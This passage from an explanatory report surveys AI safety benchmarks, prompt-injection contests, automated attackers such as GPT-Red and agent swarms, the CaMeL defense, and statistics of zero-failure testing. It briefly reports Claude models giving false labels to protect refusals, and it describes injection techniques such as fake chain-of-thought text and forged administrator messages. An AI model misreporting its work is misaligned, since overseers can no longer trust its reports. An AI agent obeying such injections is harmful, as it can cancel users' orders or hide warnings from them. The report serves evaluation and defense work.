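Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and again found a problem with BBQ. The models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A near-perfect score may therefore mainly show that a model reads carefully, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model.

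They also found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. One of the tests may be faulty, or the tests may define the concept in different but reasonable ways. Either way, a perfect score on one test of bias is weak evidence about how a model would do on another.

Even a single benchmark can measure several different behaviors. Stewart and colleagues tried to predict which HarmBench cases each model would pass, and their predictions were better with three numbers per model than with one. The three numbers covered direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context and copyrighted text. If HarmBench measured only a general tendency to refuse, one number should have predicted the results about as well. On cases held back from the analysis, using three numbers reduced the average penalty for wrong predictions (*log-loss*) from 0.322 to 0.258, which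 means the typical probability assigned to the correct result rose from about 72% to 77%.

Copyright differed most from the other two. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends mainly on whether it memorized the lyric, not on whether it recognizes harm. Two models with the same overall score can therefore have different weaknesses, and a developer can improve the score by reducing copyright failures without making dangerous requests less likely to succeed.

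Reviews of AI benchmarks have found weaknesses that make a ceiling score harder to interpret. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) classified 210 safety benchmarks by hand in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. Of these, 89% used fixed data, which developers can train on, and 68% tested only isolated, single-message exchanges. 81% covered only risks that their designers had defined in advance, and only 34% stated which risks they left out. The researchers advise treating these counts as indications of a trend, not as exact measurements. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on AI benchmarks. Only 16% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026). Without these, readers cannot tell whether the leading models differ.

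### What developers do with saturated tests

Standard Disallowed Content, one of OpenAI's main safety tests, checks whether a model refuses requests for hateful material, illicit advice and other forbidden content. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that recent models performed close to perfectly on the test and that it "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" in safety. The company introduced a harder test and planned to stop publishing results for the old one.

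The new set, Production Benchmarks, uses difficult examples based on real conversations. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.5 Instant card that it built these tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. It still used them in the August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card.

Building a new test set from cases the old model failed solves the problem of easy cases, but a 10% failure rate on that set does not mean that the model fails in 10% of ordinary conversations. The selection may also make the next model look better than it is. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the old model would probably have passed some of the selected cases on a second attempt. A developer would need to run the old model on the set again to see how much of an improvement is real.

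Anthropic has handled saturation in other ways. For Claude Sonnet 5, it kept its tests of longer conversations but updated them to reflect new threats. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it tested whether a version of the model without refusal training could run an online influence campaign. That version scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic reported the score with the caution that the test "appears saturated" and relies on simulation.

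A high score on a test of a dangerous ability is bad news. Once models reach the top score, the test can no longer show that a new model is too weak to be dangerous, and the developer needs a harder test or stronger safeguards. When a refusal test is saturated, remaining failures may go unnoticed.

### Why keep a saturated test?

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not bad in itself. If a test is valid and covers its subject well, scores near the ceiling can mean that models have mastered the task. The three easy sets in HELM Safety probably reflect some real progress. One of them, AnthropicRedTeam, grew out of attempts to provoke harmful answers from 2022 models, and almost all of the 81 models now pass almost every case. Some developers may have trained on the set, which has been public for years, but the narrow claim that current models usually refuse plainly harmful requests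 has good support.

A saturated test is also useful for catching a *regression*, the return of a failure that developers had fixed, even when it can't rank the best models. Suppose a model fails 0.5% of the cases in a 500-case test, which is two or three cases. If its successor has a true failure rate of 5%, it will fail about 25, an increase that is easy to notice. The same test could not detect an improvement from 0.5% to 0.25%, because the expected number of failures would fall only from 2.5 to 1.25.

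Such an alarm is useful because a new model can be less safe than its predecessor, as Claude Mythos 5 was on Anthropic's tests of restraint. Running an old test on each new model costs little. But if a developer keeps running it and stops publishing the results, outsiders lose a way to notice when an old failure comes back.

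## Autumn 2026: prompt injection scores near zero and a stronger attacker

By autumn 2026, the best-known public tests of prompt injection had also saturated, with the most resistant models almost never following the injections. In November, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a stronger automated attacker could still hijack Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, in about a third of their scenarios.

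### The tests that models outgrew

The fixed injections in AgentDojo and similar early benchmarks stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the Google DeepMind study. That date seems too early for some models, because AgentDojo's stock injection still sometimes hijacked an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in the October 2025 retest of twelve defenses.

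Developers also made progress against adaptive attacks. Google DeepMind began running them continuously against each version of Gemini, an approach it describes in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, the success rate of one such attack fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5.

### The Gray Swan contest

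*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test with human attackers, a three-week public contest that Gray Swan held in late 2025. Gray Swan designed the contest with the UK AISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

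The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Contestants had to get the agent to take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. An injection in a marketing message has to make the assistant mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also judged whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack.

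Contestants could read the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often lack this information. The organizers also asked companies to turn off any filters around their models. But each attack had to work in a single turn.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. These are shares of all attempts, including early drafts that contestants never submitted for judging. Contestants still found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

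Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. By autumn 2026, according to the Google DeepMind study, less than 1% of attacks transferred from the contest worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because replaying attacks that people had adapted to other models is a static test. Most of the 2,679 attacks had also worked on models that were easy to hijack, and such attacks rarely work on stronger models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Those 44 are only 1.6% of the set. If the later tests used a similar mix, a model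 could be hijacked by more than half of the 44, resist everything else and still score below 1%.

Many attacks were also near-copies of one another. One group of 63 attacks shared a template that included a fake control panel and a claim that the agent was inside a simulation. With minimal changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Training a model to resist it could make dozens of recorded attacks fail at once but do little to stop a contestant who invents a new kind of attack.

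Gray Swan responded to saturation by announcing, in *Your AI agent can be compromised you'd never know*, that it would repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models.

### GPT-Red: training the attacker and the defender together

Human contests are too small and too infrequent to supply all the attacks that developers need for training. OpenAI therefore trained a model to produce them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a form of *self-play*, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn from the same contests. Each round goes as follows:

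1. The training program picks a task for a defender, such as searching the web, and a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, such as one search result.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, for example to make the defender send private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker writes an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it before submitting a final version.
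4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider could not reach.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the final version works. The defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task. Training then adjusts both models.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest safety training run ever documented.

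GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the Gray Swan contest and succeeded far more often than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. They also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office and takes customers' messages on Slack. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red forged data to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a product worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

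OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The improvement was large for "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the model's own written reasoning so that it mistakes the attacker's instruction for its own conclusion. In a test where the attacker writes directly in the chat, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

The other results for GPT-5.6 depended on how far the test was from its training:

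| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Replayed human attacks from the Gray Swan contest | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, plus kinds of task left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test set |

The last row is a better test of a general repair than the first, which on its own might lead someone to declare the problem solved. OpenAI trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also excluded from training all tasks in which the agent works on software. Grading errors might keep even a perfect defender below 100%, but they probably don't explain all of the shortfall.

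The figure of under 4% measures GPT-5.6's resistance to the same attacker whose injections the model had trained on. It is also a share of all attempts, and a patient attacker can make many attempts. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as "far from solved".

### When more attacks make a weaker defense

The range of techniques in a set of attacks limits how well training on them works. In November 2026, Zorz reported an experiment in which a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

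The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and the other copy in 11 of 40 (27.5%).

The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick across tasks. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks compared wording. According to RL-Hammer's developers, the tool could pass its check by changing capitalization or adding unrelated words to an attack.

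A gap of eight tasks could be chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. Simple attacks had already beaten the untrained model on all 40 tasks, so the rates are higher than they would be on typical tasks. The experiment also compared the output of two tools, which may differ in more than repetition. It does show that the number of attacks a developer has trained on is a poor measure of protection, but not that training on the larger collection was worse than no training.

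The researchers built an alternative, PIPETTE, which gives the attack tool extra reward for techniques it has not used before. Against agents trained with PIPETTE, stock injections on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers that kept revising their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. *AutoPI* (2026) presents another attack tool that makes variety of technique an explicit goal, whereas most earlier tools aimed only for a high success rate and few queries.

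### Sixteen agents and 320 tries

The near-zero scores of autumn 2026 could mean that models had learned to resist injections or that the attackers were too weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* tested these explanations with 100 new scenarios and a stronger attacker.

In each scenario, the agent has tools from two unrelated fields. The user's task requires tools from only one field, and the injection is an instruction to take an action in the other. In the study's example, an agent books a tutoring session, and the booking confirmation contains a planted instruction to record blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health tracker. The attack counts as successful only if the agent uses the right tool with almost exactly the specified values.

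The researchers chose harmless actions because a model that is about to follow an injected instruction may stop if it recognizes the action as dangerous, such as sending a password to a stranger. In a test with harmful goals, that model would appear to resist injections when it had only recognized the harm. The researchers also argue that agents should not take unrelated actions, even harmless ones, and that harmless steps can add up to an attack. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine jobs for an administrator, but together they amount to ransomware.

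The attacker consisted of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. They proposed injections, saw how close each one came to succeeding, and shared notes and their best attempts. Each agent had 20 tries, or 320 in total per scenario. A model counted as resisting a scenario if none of the tries worked.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted.

| Target | 150 tries by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 tries by Gemini 4 Argon | 320 tries by Gemini 4 Argon |
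|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon also resisted in 100% of scenarios when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash. A developer with only these three weaker attackers would have found no successful hijacks in 100 scenarios. In the same scenarios, copies of Argon hijacked it in 13 with the same 150 tries and in 34 with the full budget. Since the scenarios didn't change, the difference comes from the attacker's strength and persistence. In a further comparison, Argon resisted weaker attackers slightly less often, 99.1% of the time against Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 97% against Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

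Even 66% may overstate Argon's resistance. In the main experiments, the attacking agents started with a fixed list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. In a separate experiment, the agents started with an empty list and added whatever worked, for use in later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to 150 tries by Argon was then 5%, down from 34% with the fixed list. The study reports no such experiment with Argon as the target.

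Other features of the study make its results look worse than they would in real use. The researchers switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and the injection defenses that run outside the model, so they tested the model alone rather than the product customers use. The targets were also harmless, and Argon might have refused many harmful actions, so the 34% success rate is not an estimate of how often an attacker could steal a user's money.

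One smaller experiment kept the outside defenses on and used harmful goals. Agents based on GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with at most 25 tries per scenario, and succeeded in six. An openly available adaptive attack succeeded in two. Without outside defenses, Gemini 3.6 Flash had resisted GLM-5.3 in only about 11% of the scenarios with harmless goals. The defenses, the harmful goals and the lower limit on tries could each explain the improvement, and the study does not separate their effects.

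The study did not test any OpenAI or Anthropic model, so it does not show how GPT-5.6 or recent Claude models would have done. For Gemini, it shows that near-zero scores on replayed attacks do not mean the problem is solved. It also gives evidence of progress. Against the same attacker with the full budget, resistance rose from 1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 66% for Argon.

### Managing a risk that may never go away

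By December 2025, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had both concluded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI compares it to online scams, which people also keep adapting. The company tries to find attacks before outsiders do, using an automated attacker that searches for new ways to hijack its browser agent. Each discovery leads to further training and to changes in monitoring and other safeguards. In one attack it found, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

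OpenAI expects to stay ahead of outside attackers because its own attacker has more computing power and can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. The Google DeepMind results support the idea that seeing the reasoning helps an attacker. Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92% when attacking agents based on Gemini 3.8 Flash could read its reasoning. But outsiders' attackers improve too. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, each hijacked Argon in about 3% of scenarios without seeing its reasoning.

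Google DeepMind similarly stated in May 2025 that no model is completely immune and that the company's goal was to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre compares language models to *confused deputies*, programs with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix this weakness in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage a confused model can do. David C also passes on the rule that a model reading material from a person should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading an email from a stranger would then be unable to make payments, because the stranger can't make them.

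This argument is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from the model itself, but it does not show that the failure rate must stay high. Human employees can be confused too, and companies still let them make payments. The risk depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and what the agent can do. David C worries that companies will learn this slowly. Web developers adopted the standard fix for SQL injection only after a decade of breaches, and a similar wave of breaches could follow as companies add language models to most of their software.

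### CaMeL: limiting what untrusted text can cause

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further than most in following the advice to constrain the system around the model. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* repeats a description of CaMeL as treating language models as "fundamentally untrusted components" inside a secure framework. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of little progress.

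Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the latest invoice from a plumber and send the total to the user's accountant. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program finds the invoice, extracts the total, looks up the accountant's address in the user's contacts and sends a message.
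2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program line by line.
3. To extract the total, the interpreter passes the invoice to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The program treats that model's answer as a piece of data and never as an instruction.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may receive it. Anything computed from the data inherits these labels.
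5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, the policy might allow financial details to go only to addresses in the user's contacts. If an action breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user for approval.

If the invoice contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward all the user's email to a stranger, the quarantined model may well be fooled, but it cannot send anything. The privileged model never reads the text, so the text cannot add a step to the program. This protection does not depend on any model detecting the attack, so a cleverer injection does not weaken it. It would probably have stopped nearly all the attacks in the Google DeepMind study, because a program for booking a tutoring session does not need a step that records blood pressure.

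The guarantee holds only if the interpreter has no relevant bugs and the policy forbids the right things. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using the design in companies, finds a weakness in the choice of Python, because some of its features, such as how errors redirect a program, make it difficult to prove where information can flow. An error that occurs only when a document contains a certain word could reveal something about the document, even if the program never sends the document to anyone. The paper proposes a simpler language designed for security.

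Agents built this way complete fewer tasks. A user might ask an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, but a model that isn't allowed to read the email can't plan the steps. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper that Willison quotes, accepts this tradeoff and proposes several designs that stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The size of the loss depends on the tasks and the policy. With Progent, the policy-checking system described earlier, an agent under attack completed about two-fifths fewer tasks than it otherwise would have. Developers can recover some of this loss by letting the agent ask for approval more often, but users who have to approve many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

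CaMeL also doesn't prevent every harm. An injection can make the quarantined model return a false total, and the accountant will receive it because the user asked the assistant to send a total. Attacks like those in the Gray Swan contest, where the harmful action resembles the agent's normal work, could exploit this. If a program already marks unimportant emails as read, and the quarantined model classifies several emails together, text in one of them might cause it to classify an email about a contract deadline as unimportant. A stricter policy could require the user's approval before the assistant marks anything as read, but then the assistant would save the user little work.

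## How much a clean test record can prove

When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate is still unknown, but under certain assumptions simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on it. This limit falls slowly as the number of trials grows, so a widely used product could pass a typical safety test without a failure and still fail thousands of times.

### The limit after zero failures

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

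p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3/n approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without any deaths or complications. By this rule, a surgeon who has performed 60 operations without cutting a bile duct cannot rule out a rate of one in 20.

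| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 139,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | about 15,000 |
| 3 million | one in a million | 1 |

The first row applies to the simulations of sabotage and fraud that Lynch and colleagues ran 20 times per model. The last column multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends the same calculation with measured rates, because models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures. The expected number also depends on what counts as a failure. The paper compares counting only harmful answers with broader counts that include gibberish and other failures to refuse.

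The figures in the table are upper limits, and the true failure rate could be zero in every row. One failure in 200 trials raises the limit only from 1.5% to about 2.35%, so a developer has little statistical reason to keep the record clean by explaining away an isolated failure.

### What repetition does

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 0.1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts. After 200 clean trials, the success rate could still be 1.5%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

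This formula overstates the danger when some targets are much harder than others. In the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded in 4.7% of cases. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100. The reported figures were 33.6% and 63%, probably because attackers quickly beat the easy cases and then made slow progress on the rest.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these differences by drawing each request's success probability from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. If the attacker picks a new request at random for every attempt, the simple formula still holds, with p equal to the average success probability, α/(α + β). If the attacker keeps trying the same request, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks only in proportion to N^(−α)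 when N is large.

### Five assumptions

The 3/n limit depends on five assumptions. Most of them can hold, at least roughly, for ordinary misbehavior such as inventing a citation, but attacks violate several.

| Assumption | Ordinary misbehavior | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The trials are a random sample of real use | Holds if developers sample real conversations | Fails, because attackers write inputs that ordinary users do not |
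| The trials are independent | Fails if many cases are near-copies | Fails, because attackers learn from earlier attempts |
| The judge catches every failure | Doubtful if the model hides what it did | Holds better if software checks for a forbidden action |
| The model stays the same | Fails after every update | Fails after every update |
| Nobody searches for the worst input | Mostly holds | Fails |

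Even small differences between test cases and real use can matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that were not meant as tricks. The estimated rate of harmful answers from Microsoft's small model Phi-4 was about one in a million when it was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when it was asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". The second wording was the worst of the 25, so it is not typical, but ordinary users also phrase the same question in many ways.

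Running the same cases repeatedly does not make up for having few of them. Suppose a developer runs ten scenarios 20 times each and sees no failures. The 200 runs limit the average failure rate on those ten scenarios to 1.5%. But the developer has only ten trials for estimating the share of all similar scenarios in which the model would misbehave, so the limit on that share is 26%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which even small departures from independence significantly affected reliability estimates.

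A judge that catches only half the failures doubles the limit, to 6/n. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, the record stays clean however many trials the developer runs. The Claude models that gave false labels to protect refusals they approved of could produce such a record.

The last assumption matters most for security, because the 3/n limit applies only to the success rate of attackers like the ones in the test. For example, Gemini 4 Argon resisted a weaker model's attacks in all 100 scenarios, which implies a limit of about 3%. But copies of Argon with 320 tries hijacked it in 34 of them.

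### Why testing alone cannot prove very low failure rates

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A computer that just met this limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

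Testers could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program, whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why fixing bugs makes software more reliable at a slowing rate. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and there is no limit to how much worse that bug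 might be, so engineers have to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure before they can trust the fix.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record is worth to an observer who has no other information about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. If we count trials instead of hours, then after 200 clean trials there is an even chance of a failure within the next 200.

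AI developers usually need less reliability than aircraft makers, and they can test many copies of a model at once. Three million short conversations are expensive but feasible. In a 2011 article, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test setup and the program that judges the results can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, on what anyone could prove. What a tester can prove depends on the system and the available evidence.

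### Adding evidence about the design

An assessor who knows how a system works can use that knowledge along with the test results. *Bayesian* methods start with a prior probability, which expresses what the assessor believes before the test, and update it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini used such a method in 1993 and found that it helped only modestly. For example, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a developer whose last eight repairs all held can be 90% confident that the ninth will hold.

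Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, make a stronger case for combining the two kinds of evidence. They study self-driving cars, which combine machine learning with simpler safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers may be able to verify the simpler parts by conventional means. The assessor states only a confidence θ, before road testing, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Zhao and colleagues then assume the least favorable prior that fits this statement. After n clean trials, the probability that the failure rate is no higher than some less demanding level p is at least

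θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the goal ε is one failure in 100,000 trials, and the assessor wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal, 755 clean trials are enough, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/n rule. The number rises to about 2,970 if the prior confidence is 50%, and to about 5,190 if it is 10%. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the failure rate is within the limit, whereas the 95% in the 3/n rule means only that a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance if the rate were above the limit.

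An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), compares the 69 million miles of driving required under this approach with the 275 million required under the classical one. But in a case with 43 deaths, this approach required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives, because it makes no optimistic assumptions about the prior.

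For language models, θ is hard to justify. Engineers can inspect the ordinary software in a design like CaMeL, which may justify high confidence in it, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights in the same way to confirm that training has removed a behavior. An assessor would have to base θ on how similar repairs turned out, and the record of prompt injection defenses does not support a value of 90%.

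*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that even priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice when no event has occurred. After 200 clean trials, two common ones, the uniform and Jeffreys priors, give expected failure rates of 0.50% and 0.25%. The paper recommends using all available information openly, because a deliberately pessimistic figure can distort later decisions.

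### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the variation in a language model's answers to predict failures that have not yet occurred in testing. It calls the probability that a query produces the unwanted behavior the query's *elicitation probability*. Even when every sampled answer in a test is harmless, some queries may have a much higher elicitation probability than others.

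The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving each time queries become ten times rarer, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will have at least 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 queries might show no failures, but the trend would predict failures at a larger scale.

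Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using up to 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe.

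Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, such as a statement that mixing bleach and vinegar makes chlorine gas. Researchers can calculate this from the model's output probabilities without sampling answers, but a real answer could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

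The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. It therefore works better for ordinary misbehavior, where a developer can sample past conversations, than for attacks by people who adapt. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size. A service with a billion queries a day would need a much larger extrapolation from a similar test.

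Measuring a small chance of a harmful answer takes many samples. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful questions to five small open models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully on a single try and 74% at least once in 10,000 tries per question. Some of that increase could come from errors by the judge that labeled the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if the model never answered harmfully.

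To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations to make it more willing to answer harmful questions, sampled from this altered model, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge finds answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and q(x) is the altered model's. If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

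Angell and colleagues combined this with the kind of forecast Jones and colleagues proposed. Estimates from 30% of the reworded questions were good predictors of the worst cases among the other 70%. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it can miss a type of failure that the altered model rarely produces. The researchers tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

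*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the altered model. Its method samples from the original model and periodically shifts sampling toward partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal representations. Any such method can still return an estimate of exactly zero, which some common scoring rules penalize infinitely if the true probability is above zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite and lets developers choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

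### When finding and fixing attacks is enough

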